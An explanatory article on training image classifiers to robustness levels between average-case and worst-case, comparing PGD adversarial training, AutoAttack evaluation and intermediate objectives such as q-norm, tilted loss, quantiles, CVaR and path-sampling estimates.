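# Training neural networks to robustness levels between the average case and the worst case

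## What do average-case and worst-case robustness mean?

In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change slightly. Researchers have studied robustness most closely in image classification, because a change too small for a person to see can make an otherwise accurate neural network mislabel a photograph. They measure it in two main ways. Average-case robustness is performance on small random changes, such as those a noisy camera sensor might produce. Worst-case robustness, or adversarial robustness, is performance on the most damaging small change, the one an attacker would look for. A network can withstand nearly all random changes to an image and still mislabel every image when an attacker chooses the change. Since 2021, several groups have tried to define levels of robustness between these two and to train networks to a chosen level.

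### The classifier, the loss and the allowed changes

A classifier takes an input x, here an image, and assigns a probability to each possible label. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss ℓ. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label y. The loss on an image is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives 1%.

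Much of the evidence comes from two datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and lorries. Both are tiny by present standards, so experiments on them need little compute.

A perturbation δ is an array that the experimenter adds to an image of the same shape. The perturbation set contains every allowed δ, usually all those that change no pixel value by more than a radius ε. CIFAR-10 images store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so the usual ε of 8/255 allows each number to change by at most 8. On MNIST, where values run from 0 to 1, the usual ε is 0.3.

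These sizes are largely convention. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, suggested a lower limit. An ordinary digital image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. They also noted that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the digits easily after changes of 0.25 in either direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave an upper limit, since anyone who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Between these limits, choosing ε means judging that changes of that size don't alter what the picture shows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such sets are a very limited model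 of real threats, but defend them on the ground that a network that fails here will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too.

### Three things to minimise

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write out the training objectives in a common notation. In simplified form, with E for the average over labelled images:

| Training method | Quantity to minimise |
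|---|---|
| Standard training | E[ ℓ(x, y) ] |
| Noise training | E[ average over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) ] |
| Adversarial training | E[ maximum over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) ] |

Standard training lowers the average loss on unperturbed images. Noise training lowers the average loss over random perturbations drawn from a specified distribution, often uniform over the perturbation set. Adversarial training takes the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause for each image and lowers the average of these losses. All three methods average over images, so "worst case" refers to the worst perturbation of each image, not the worst image in the dataset.

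Noise training is easy to run, since one random draw per image already gives a usable estimate of the average. The maximum is much harder. Nobody can try every perturbation of an image with 3,072 pixel values, and the loss has many separate peaks inside the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues approximated the highest peak with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that climbs the loss in small steps. On CIFAR-10 they gave it seven steps of size 2, with ε at 8, both in units of 1/255. One step of training then goes like this:

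1. Take a training image and add a random perturbation from inside the set. Say that one pixel value was 120 and the draw adds 5, so that it becomes 125.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction that raises the loss. Move every pixel by 2 in its own direction, whatever the size of the gradient. If the direction for our pixel is up, it goes to 127, and on the next pass to 129.
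3. Project back into the set. A value of 129 is 9 above the original, so the algorithm returns it to 128. With this kind of set, projection is just clipping, pixel by pixel. Gradient step and projection alternate until the attack has taken its seven steps.
4. Give the network the finished image with its original label, and change the weights slightly to lower the loss on it, as in standard training.

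The gradient step and the projection together are δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ℓ), −ε, ε), where α is the step size. Each new batch requires a new attack because the weights have changed. Seven attack steps and one weight update take about eight times as much gradient computation as standard training, which is why much later work looks for methods that require less computation.

The weight update treats the perturbed image as fixed data, although the perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation by which the gradient at a maximising perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the maximum. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for neural networks, which have kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The update is therefore justified empirically, by the steady fall in adversarial loss during training.

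### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under a specific attack. The attack can miss damaging perturbations, so measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy. A stronger attack may find more of these perturbations and lower the measured accuracy.

In the original experiments, the upper bound on worst-case accuracy fell as the attacks got stronger. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy against PGD with 40 steps and a single start, but 89.3% against 100 steps and 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network fell from 50.0% against seven steps to 45.8% against twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as a sign that gradient-based attacks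 would not find much higher losses, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

Other people's defences fared a good deal worse. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the trouble to PGD's fixed step size and part to cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and the attack has no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed suite of four attacks:

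- an improved PGD on cross-entropy, which sets its own step size;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores;
- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack runs a suite of four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.67% accuracy against the improved PGD attack on cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% against the full suite. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

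AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, invites attacks designed for a particular defence wherever AutoAttack seems to have overestimated robustness. It remains the most widely used leaderboard for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). A lower bound requires a proof that accuracy will never fall below the stated level, as the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) explains. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison, the proven lower bound is 93.32% and the AutoAttack upper bound is 93.96%, a gap of only 0.64 percentage points. They judged that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations.

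Average-case robustness is easier to estimate than worst-case robustness. Carlini and colleagues write that it is often enough to take the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand random samples.

### Four measures on one image

Suppose a network labels a test image correctly, labels 97 of 100 randomly perturbed copies correctly, and fails on a perturbation that PGD finds. The four common measures give the following results for this image.

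| Measure | Question about the image | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Is the unperturbed image correct? | 1 |
| Adversarial accuracy | Is it still correct under the named attack? | 0 |
| Probabilistic robustness (PR) | What share of random perturbations leaves it correct? | 0.97 |
| ProbAcc(0.05) | Is that share at least 95%? | 1 |
| ProbAcc(0.01) | Is that share at least 99%? | 0 |

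The last two rows are the same measure, ProbAcc(ρ), at two tolerances. A test-set figure is the average of these scores over many images. PR goes back to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018), which estimated the probability that a network violates a desired property when inputs come from a stated distribution. It used a sampling technique for rare events because plain sampling finds few or no failures when they are very unlikely. ProbAcc comes from Robey and colleagues, who wanted each image to pass or fail against a threshold because many easy images can raise an average.

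A hundred samples is a small number for testing a strict threshold. An image whose true PR is 98% should fail at ρ = 0.01, but it passes about 40% of the time because 100 draws happen to include at most one error.

Real networks can score very differently on the four measures. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, after standard training on CIFAR-10. The network's clean accuracy was 94.85%. At radius 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, its PR was 97.64% and its ProbAcc(0.01) was 89.82%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%.

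Percentages from different papers can have different denominators. Zhang and colleagues compute PR and ProbAcc only over images that the network classifies correctly, and they report that the code of Robey and colleagues also includes misclassified images. Counting misclassified images as failures would lower the 89.82% above to about 85% of all test images. Both papers compute adversarial accuracy over the whole test set, so a PR figure and an adversarial figure in the same row of a table may be computed over different sets of images.

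### What is wrong with the two extremes

Average-case robustness is criticised for overlooking small regions of high loss. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training on random noise gives little protection against an attack. They attacked an MNIST network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step relative of PGD, and it misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. They explain that random noise has on average no component along any particular direction, so in many cases it does not make the image any harder to classify. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) shows a similar gap between random and optimised versions of distortions other than pixel noise. With snowfall, for example, light optimised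 snow causes more errors than heavy random snow.

Critics of worst-case robustness make the opposite complaint, that regions of negligible probability may determine it. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), give the example of Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the worst perturbation can lie arbitrarily far from the image, which makes the maximum loss meaningless. But Gaussian samples are rarely good adversarial examples, so the average loss is too weak a test. They think it very likely that people want something in between. Robey and colleagues add that adversarial training overcompensates for rare events, which lowers clean accuracy.

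The idea that people want a middle level of robustness is a guess about users that neither paper tests. The complaint about negligible regions also assumes that nobody is choosing the perturbation. An attacker who can follow a gradient can use such a region as well as any other, even if random sampling would hit it only once in a billion draws.

Whether average-case or worst-case robustness is the right requirement depends on where the perturbations come from. For sensor noise, where the distribution is known and an occasional error is tolerable, the average case is the natural measure. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strong for such inputs and that practical networks are unlikely to meet them. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* adds that a large loss of clean accuracy may be unreasonable where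 attacks are improbable and mistakes do little harm. But somebody gains when a spam filter or a malware detector fails, so the defender has to assume that an attacker who knows how the defence works will search for the worst input.

Carlini and colleagues recommend worst-case tests even where no attacker exists, for systems that must almost never fail. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. If a strong adversary cannot make the system fail, that is good evidence that it will not fail by chance either.

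### Three meanings of "intermediate"

Researchers ask for less than full worst-case robustness in at least three ways, and results about one need not carry over to the others.

One way to weaken the worst-case requirement is to shrink the perturbation radius. Adversarial training at 4/255 is still a worst-case method, but over a smaller set of perturbations. The radius greatly affects measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested kept 9.92% accuracy at 8/255 and 47.97% at 4/255.

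Another way to train between the average case and the worst case is to mix the two objectives. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised α times the clean loss plus (1 − α) times the loss on FGSM examples. They set α to 0.5 and did not explore other values. Changing α changes the relative weight of the two losses but not the radius of the attack.

The remaining way is to keep the radius and weaken the adversary within it, for instance by requiring correct answers on 99% of the perturbations up to 8/255 instead of all of them. This differs from shrinking the radius. With 3,072 pixel values, the perturbations up to 4/255 fill one part in 2^3072 of the set up to 8/255, so a network could in principle be right on the whole smaller set and wrong on nearly every random draw from the larger one. It could also be right on 99% of the larger set and wrong on a perturbation of size 1/255. Rice and colleagues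 and Robey and colleagues mean robustness to this weaker adversary when they write of robustness between the average and the worst case, but they disagree about how to weaken it.

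## How can a level of robustness between the two be defined?

For a given image and network, if the perturbation δ is drawn at random from a stated distribution, for instance uniformly from the perturbation set, the loss on the perturbed image is a random number. Noise training lowers its average, and adversarial training lowers its maximum. Researchers define levels of robustness in between by replacing the average or maximum with another summary of the same random number, with a parameter that adjusts it from mild to severe. They still average the result over images.

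Suppose that, for one image, the loss is 5 on 1% of perturbations and 0.1 on the other 99%. With cross-entropy, a loss of 5 means that the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.7%. The average loss is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.149, while the maximum is 5.

### Averaging powers and exponentials

Rice and colleagues raise the loss to a power q, average over the random perturbations, and take the q-th root:

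q-norm loss = (average of ℓ^q)^(1/q)

At q = 1, the q-norm loss is the ordinary average. Raising q increases the ratio of large losses to small ones, so the large ones dominate the average. At q = 10, the loss of 5 becomes 9,765,625, while the loss of 0.1 becomes one ten-billionth. The average of these powers is about 97,656, and its tenth root is 3.15. At q = 100, the q-norm loss is 4.77, close to the maximum of 5.

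The tilted loss does a similar job with exponentials:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of exp(t × ℓ))

At t = 1, the two losses in the example become 148.4 and 1.105. Their weighted average is 2.578, and the natural logarithm of that average gives a tilted loss of 0.95. At t = 10, the tilted loss is 4.54. When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is roughly the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the loss, so a slight tilt mildly penalizes losses that differ a lot between perturbations. The idea long predates its use in machine learning. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) traces it to the entropic risk function of Howard and Matheson (1972).

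Robey and colleagues write the tilted loss as an average over perturbations and credit it to two papers by Tian Li, Ahmad Beirami and their co-authors, *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) and *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021). But those papers average over training examples, with one loss per example inside the logarithm. A large t in their formula focuses training on the hardest images in the dataset and doesn't account for how any image might change.

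Li and colleagues' robustness experiments even use a negative t, which reduces the influence of large losses. In one, they trained a model to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the training targets with random numbers. Setting t to −2 cut the test error from 2.83 to 1.10, because the corrupted examples then had little influence on training. The researchers left adversarial robustness to future work.

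Li and colleagues also describe a two-level version of their framework, with one tilt within groups of examples and another across groups. If each group held the perturbed copies of a single image, a tilt within groups and a plain average across them would give the formula of Robey and colleagues. The tilt over perturbations is thus a natural adaptation of the framework, but the good results that Li and colleagues report are not evidence for it.

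### Quantiles and tail averages

Robey and colleagues prefer to discard a fixed share ρ of the perturbations, the worst ones, and take the highest loss among the rest. More exactly, the quantile loss is the smallest number u such that the loss exceeds u on at most a share ρ of perturbations. In the example, the 5% quantile loss is 0.1, because the discarded 5% includes all the damaging perturbations. It stays at 0.1 as ρ shrinks to 1%, and jumps to 5 for any smaller ρ.

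The quantile loss doesn't depend on how high the loss is on the discarded perturbations. If the loss on the damaging 1% were 500 instead of 5, the 5% quantile loss would still be 0.1. The unperturbed image can be discarded like any other, because it corresponds to a single perturbation, δ = 0. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) proposes a modified definition for problems with two classes.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages the worst share ρ instead of discarding it. The worst 5% in the example consists of the 1% with loss 5 and another 4% with loss 0.1, so CVaR is (0.01 × 5 + 0.04 × 0.1) / 0.05 = 1.08. With a loss of 500 it would be about 100. An equivalent formula avoids sorting the perturbations:

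CVaR = minimum over α of [ α + (1/ρ) × average of max(ℓ − α, 0) ]

The best α is the threshold where the worst share begins. Here it is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + 20 × 0.01 × 4.9 = 1.08 again. CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile loss at the same ρ, which is why Robey and colleagues minimise CVaR when they train.

Entropic value at risk connects the quantile loss with the tilt. Its derivation starts from the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality in probability theory. For any positive t, the probability that the loss reaches u is at most the average of exp(t × ℓ) divided by exp(t × u). Set that bound equal to ρ and solve for u, and the result is the tilted loss plus (1/t) × log(1/ρ). The loss exceeds this number on at most a share ρ of perturbations. Every t gives such a ceiling, and entropic value at risk is the lowest of them:

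entropic value at risk = minimum over t > 0 of [ tilted loss at t + (1/t) × log(1/ρ) ]

For the example at ρ = 5%, the minimum is 3.86, near t = 1.18. Li and colleagues cite Ahmadi-Javid's (2012) result that the quantile loss never exceeds CVaR, and CVaR never exceeds entropic value at risk. In the example, the three values are 0.1, 1.08 and 3.86, so "the 5% level" can mean very different degrees of severity.

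### The ends of each scale

The loss approaches the average over random perturbations as q falls to 1 or t falls to 0. CVaR and entropic value at risk approach the same average as ρ rises to 1. The mild end of each scale is therefore noise training, as Robey and colleagues point out, and no setting gives standard training on unperturbed images.

As ρ rises to 1, the quantile loss falls towards the lowest loss that any perturbation produces, rather than the average, because it discards nearly all the other losses. Robey and colleagues treat ρ = 1 as the average by convention. They also write that ρ = 1/2 recovers the average when the perturbation distribution is symmetric. That is wrong in general, because the losses would need to have equal mean and median. For example, if δ is uniform between −1 and 1 and the loss is δ², the perturbations are symmetric, but the average loss is 1/3 and the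 median loss is 1/4. The error has little effect on their method, because they consider only small values of ρ important in practice.

At the severe end, all these definitions approach the essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero. This can be lower than the true maximum. Suppose the loss in the example rises to 1,000 at exactly one perturbation and stays the same everywhere else. The maximum becomes 1,000, but a uniform random draw has zero probability of hitting that point. The averages of ℓ, ℓ^q and exp(t × ℓ) therefore stay the same for every q and t, and so do their limits.

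For a real network, the two usually coincide. Cross-entropy changes continuously with the pixel values, so perturbations close to the worst one are nearly as bad, and together they have positive probability. Rice and colleagues therefore claim the adversarial loss as the limit of the q-norm only for smooth losses, and exclude the loss that records only whether a prediction is right or wrong. The problem does not arise for Li and colleagues, because they average over a finite list of N training examples, each with weight 1/N, so an infinite t gives the true maximum over the list.

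In practice, finite values of q matter more, and there the q-norm can be far below the worst-case loss. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, Rice and colleagues estimated a q-norm loss of 0.45 at q = 1, 0.84 at q = 10, 2.72 at q = 100 and 4.99 at q = 1,000, while PGD found an average loss of 18.14. The q-norm figures are sampling estimates, and the true norms may be higher, but a gap of this kind is unsurprising. If the loss is M on a region of probability p and close to zero elsewhere, the q-norm is about M × p^(1/q). With thousands of pixel values, p can be extremely small. At q = 1,000, even a region of probability 10^−300 would give a norm of about M/2.

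### An adversary with a limited choice

Most of these formulas also describe a game in which an adversary picks a new probability distribution over perturbations to make the defender's average loss as high as possible. The result is the average case if the adversary must keep the original distribution, and the worst case if it may put all the probability on one perturbation. The definitions in between differ in how they discourage the adversary from concentrating probability on a few perturbations.

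The natural way to measure concentration is the density, which is a perturbation's probability under the adversary divided by its original probability. CVaR caps the density at 1/ρ. At ρ = 5%, the adversary can make each damaging perturbation 20 times as likely, which raises the total probability of damaging perturbations from 1% to 20%. If the loss is 5 on damaging perturbations and 0.1 on the rest, the average loss becomes 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.08.

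The tilted loss replaces the cap with a penalty, which is subtracted from the adversary's average loss. The penalty is 1/t times the relative entropy, which is the average of the logarithm of the density under the adversary's own distribution. Li and colleagues derive this form as a case of the Donsker–Varadhan formula from probability theory. At t = 1, the adversary's best choice puts 58% of the probability on the damaging perturbations. This gives an average loss of 2.92, and subtracting the penalty of 1.97 leaves a tilted loss of 0.95. Entropic value at risk has no penalty and instead limits the relative entropy to at most log(1/ρ).

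The q-norm has a related form, which follows from Hölder's inequality. The adversary maximizes its average loss divided by the dual norm of the density, (average of density^r)^(1/r), where r = q/(q − 1). At q = 10, it does best by putting nearly all the weight on the damaging 1%. The density there is 100 and the dual norm is 1.58, so dividing the average loss of 5 by 1.58 gives 3.15. Equivalently, the adversary can be limited to weights whose dual norm is at most 1. These weights may add up to less than 100%, and here they add up to 63%.

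| Definition | Limit on the adversary | Probability on the damaging 1% | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No choice | 1% | 0.149 |
| CVaR, ρ = 5% | Density at most 20 | 20% | 1.08 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | Fee equal to the relative entropy | 58% | 0.95 |
| Entropic value at risk, ρ = 5% | Relative entropy at most 3.0 | 77% | 3.86 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | Division by the dual norm | Nearly 100% | 3.15 |
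| Maximum | None | 100% | 5 |

The third column matters for training because, when the network is trained on one of these losses, each perturbation influences the weight update in proportion to the probability the adversary gives it, apart from an overall scale factor for the q-norm. At t = 1, the damaging 1% of perturbations therefore has 58% of the influence, compared with 1% in noise training.

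The quantile loss is missing from the table because no adversary of this sort produces it. Suppose one network has a loss of 5 on 4% of perturbations and zero elsewhere, and a second network has the same loss on a separate 4%. Both have a 5% quantile loss of zero. If we average the two networks' losses on each perturbation, the result is 2.5 on 8% of perturbations, so its 5% quantile is 2.5. An adversary who picks distributions cannot gain from this averaging, because any distribution does at least as well against one of the two networks as it does against their average loss. The quantile loss is therefore not convex, which, together with its sudden jumps, makes it awkward to minimise directly.

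### When an answer is only right or wrong

Accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let p be the probability that a random perturbation makes the network fail on a given image. Each definition then depends on the loss only through p. For example, the q-norm is p^(1/q), because raising 0 or 1 to the power q doesn't change it.

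| Definition | Formula | p = 1% | p = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | p | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| q-norm, q = 10 | p^(1/q) | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Tilted loss, t = 10 | (1/t) × log(1 + p × (e^t − 1)) | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| Quantile loss, ρ = 5% | 1 if p > ρ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, ρ = 5% | p/ρ, at most 1 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| Essential supremum | 1 if p > 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a network fails on one in a million random perturbations of an image, the q-norm at q = 10 is still a quarter of the maximum loss, while CVaR and the tilted loss are close to zero. This difference matters mainly when the loss is averaged over a dataset, because for a single image, lowering any increasing function of the failure probability p means lowering p. Across a dataset, the q-norm strongly rewards reducing failure probabilities that are already tiny. The quantile loss rewards only bringing an image's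 failure probability under the threshold, and its average over images is exactly the share that fails the ProbAcc(ρ) test.

### Can anyone interpret the parameters?

Robey and colleagues claim that ρ has a practical meaning, and that neither q nor t has a clear relationship to the robustness of the trained network. If they are right, that is a strong reason to prefer their definition, because it is hard to choose a level in advance without being able to interpret it.

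The parameter ρ is a share of perturbations, so it means the same thing whatever the units of the loss, but the effect of the tilt t depends on those units. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) notes that the entropic risk measure does not scale in proportion to the losses. For example, computing cross-entropy with base-2 instead of natural logarithms multiplies every loss by 1.44, so t must be divided by 1.44 to keep the same emphasis. Rescaling the loss does not change the effect of q, but adding a constant to every loss does. The quantile selects the same perturbations after any change to the loss that preserves their order.

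"No clear relationship" is too strong, because anyone who knows q or t and the loss on an image can bound the probability of failure on that image, which is the kind of statement ρ is meant to provide. A network that mislabels an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the q-norm loss on an image is 0.4 at q = 10. By Markov's inequality, random perturbations cause an error with probability at most (0.4/0.69)^10, or about 0.4%. For a tilted loss of 0.2 at t = 10, the bound is about 0.7%.

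The same value of q or t can correspond to different tolerances ρ on different images. In the running example, entropic value at risk matches ρ = 5% with t = 1.18, but if all the losses were twice as large, the matching t would be 0.59. The bounds can also be very loose. At t = 1, the Chernoff bound guarantees that the loss exceeds 3.94 on at most 5% of perturbations, but the actual share is 1%.

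The meaning of ρ is also looser in training than in the definition, because training replaces the quantile loss with CVaR, which depends on how large the worst losses are. The example image fails on only 1% of perturbations, so it passes a 95% requirement. But its CVaR at ρ = 5% is 1.08, well above the 0.69 that would guarantee a pass, so training would keep adjusting the network to lower it.

The experiments depart further from the definition. Robey and colleagues chose ρ by cross-validation, which means they tried several values (0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4) and kept the one that performed best on held-out data. The last three aren't valid under the definition, because a share of perturbations can't exceed 1. Above ρ = 1, the CVaR formula also has no minimum, since lowering α by one unit always subtracts 1 and adds back at most 1/ρ. They report, with some surprise, that larger values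 tended to give better ProbAcc scores, and suggest that training may be unstable when ρ is small.

They also picked q and t by cross-validation, and they tuned ρ for training. As a test requirement, ρ means what it seems to mean, provided the distribution of perturbations is also stated.

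## Can a network be trained on the q-norm of its loss?

Noise training needs one random draw per image, and adversarial training needs a short attack. The q-norm loss lies between the two but has no similarly simple training procedure. Rice and colleagues, who proposed it, therefore focused mostly on estimating it for networks that were already trained. They then used the same estimator as a training objective, with mixed results.

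### Why random draws fail at large q

The obvious way to estimate the q-norm is to draw m random perturbations, raise the loss on each to the power q, average the results, and take the q-th root. At q = 1, this is ordinary noise training with several draws per image. At large q, the q-norm depends almost entirely on rare, high losses, which a modest number of draws may miss.

The image in the running example has a loss of 5 on 1% of perturbations and 0.1 on the rest, so its q-norm loss at q = 100 is 4.77. With fifty draws, the probability of missing every damaging perturbation is 0.99^50, or about 60%, and the estimate is then 0.1. If exactly one draw hits a damaging perturbation, the estimate is 4.81. The average estimate over many repetitions is about 2, but hardly any single estimate is close to that.

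The expected value of this estimate never exceeds the true norm, by Jensen's inequality, because the q-th root is a concave function. That is a good reason to treat the higher of two such estimates as the better one, as Rice and colleagues do throughout.

With plain sampling, raising q also barely changes the estimate once q is large. For m draws, the estimate is at most the highest loss in the sample and at least that loss divided by m^(1/q). With 500 draws and q = 1,000, m^(1/q) is 1.006, so the estimate is within 1% of the worst loss among 500 random perturbations. Drawing more samples helps only slowly, because a damaging region with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion draws per image to hit once.

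### A path from the average to the q-norm

Rice and colleagues instead use path sampling, a statistical method that began in physics as thermodynamic integration and estimates normalising constants. Dividing a positive function by its normalising constant makes it a probability density.

Let μ be the density of the random perturbations and ℓ(δ) the loss at perturbation δ. For any exponent s between 0 and q, give each perturbation the weight ℓ(δ)^s × μ(δ). These weights add up to

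z(s) = average of ℓ^s over random perturbations

and dividing them by z(s) gives a probability distribution, p_s. At s = 0 this is the original distribution, and z(0) = 1. As s grows, p_s concentrates on perturbations with high losses. The q-norm loss is z(q)^(1/q), so the task is to find z(q). The derivation takes four steps.

1. Differentiate log z(s) with respect to s. The derivative of ℓ^s is ℓ^s × log ℓ, so the result is the average of ℓ^s × log ℓ divided by z(s). That is the average of log ℓ under the distribution p_s.
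2. Integrate from 0 to q. Because log z(0) = 0, the integral equals log z(q).
3. Divide by q, which turns log z(q) into the logarithm of the q-norm loss. It now equals the average of log ℓ when s is uniform between 0 and q and δ comes from p_s.
4. Estimate this average from a sample. Choose m evenly spaced exponents from 0 to q, draw one perturbation δ_i from each distribution, average the logarithms of the losses, and exponentiate.

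The estimator that comes out is a geometric mean:

q-norm loss ≈ (ℓ(δ_1) × ℓ(δ_2) × … × ℓ(δ_m))^(1/m)

The parameter q affects the estimate only through the distributions that supply the samples, and nothing in the formula is raised to the power q. If the samples come from those distributions, the estimate converges to the true q-norm as m grows.

For the running example at q = 10, the true q-norm is 3.15. The damaging perturbations have a probability of 1% at s = 0, 34% at s = 1 and 96% at s = 2, so almost all of the change in the distribution happens in the first fifth of the path. With 100 exponents, about 12 samples have a loss of 0.1 and 88 have a loss of 5. Their geometric mean is 0.1^0.12 × 5^0.88, or 3.13. A hundred draws from the original distribution would include no damaging perturbations 37% of the time.

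### Sampling from the sharpened distributions

For a neural network, unlike this toy example, we don't know which perturbations are damaging, and we can't draw from p_s directly. Rice and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move a point at random under rules that make it visit each region, in the long run, in proportion to its probability. The rules need only ratios of weights, so the unknown z(s) cancels. The chain starts at a random perturbation with s = 0. For each new sample, the algorithm raises s a little and continues from the previous perturbation, so the chain starts with a distribution that is easy to sample from and follows it as it sharpens.

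For changes to pixel values they use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which borrows its rules from mechanics. It treats the perturbation as the position of a particle on a landscape where high losses are valleys. For every sample it gives the particle a random push, a momentum drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and simulates the motion for L short steps, called leapfrog steps. A leapfrog step goes like this:

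1. Change the momentum by half a step along the gradient of s × log ℓ.
2. Move the perturbation one step in the direction of the momentum.
3. Change the momentum by another half step, using the gradient at the new position.

Exact motion would keep the total energy constant. The simulated motion does so only roughly, so the algorithm corrects for the error after the L steps. If the energy has fallen, it always accepts the new perturbation. If the energy has risen by ΔH, it accepts the new perturbation with probability exp(−ΔH) and otherwise keeps the old one.

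The particle must also stay inside the perturbation set. If ε is 8, in units of 1/255, and a step takes the change in one pixel from 7 to 9, PGD would clip the change to 8. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead reflects it to 2 × 8 − 9 = 7 and reverses that pixel's momentum. Clipping is fine for an attack, which only has to reach a high loss. In a sampler, it would pile up perturbations exactly on the boundary, which has zero probability under the uniform distribution.

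Otherwise the two algorithms are similar, since both follow the gradient of the loss. At s = 0 the gradient term vanishes and the particle moves randomly. At large s the gradient dominates, and the sampler behaves much like an attack with added noise.

Rice and colleagues also tested spatial changes to CIFAR-10 images: horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and crops of up to 4 pixels. Because these changes offer no usable gradient, the team used the older random-walk Metropolis method, which proposes a random change and compares the losses before and after. If the original distribution is uniform, the method accepts any proposal that raises the loss, and accepts one that lowers it with probability (new loss / old loss)^s. A proposal that lowers the loss by 1% has a 90% chance of being accepted at s = 10 and a chance of about 1 in 23,000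 at s = 1,000.

### Estimates for trained networks

Rice and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.03. The table shows each network's average loss, estimated by path sampling, and its loss under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
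| Noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial (10-step PGD) | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

For the standard network at q = 1,000, plain sampling gives an estimate of 1.216, while path sampling gives 4.991. The gap is wider on MNIST, at 0.268 against 4.456. Both methods had the same number of steps. On CIFAR-10, for instance, plain sampling used 500 random draws and path sampling used 50 samples with 10 leapfrog steps each. A leapfrog step takes more computation than a random draw because it needs a gradient, but that hardly explains the difference. In a separate test on one batch of images, with up to 5,000 steps, the two estimates agreed at q = 1 and diverged quickly at q = 100.

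The ranking of the networks on CIFAR-10 depends on q. At q = 1, the adversarially trained network has a loss of 0.733, against 0.453 for the standard network. From q = 10 onwards, the standard network has the higher loss of the two. The noise-trained network still has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one at q = 10. But the adversarially trained network's loss hardly changes between q = 1 and q = 100, and by q = 100 it is far lower than the loss of either of the others. Rice and colleagues call this a clear trade-off between classifiers that optimise different measures, and the CIFAR-10 results support that description.

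Even q = 1,000 falls short of the worst case, because the most damaging perturbations can be extremely improbable when an image has thousands of pixel values. The severity of a given q therefore depends on image size, and a value chosen on MNIST would probably be milder on a large photograph.

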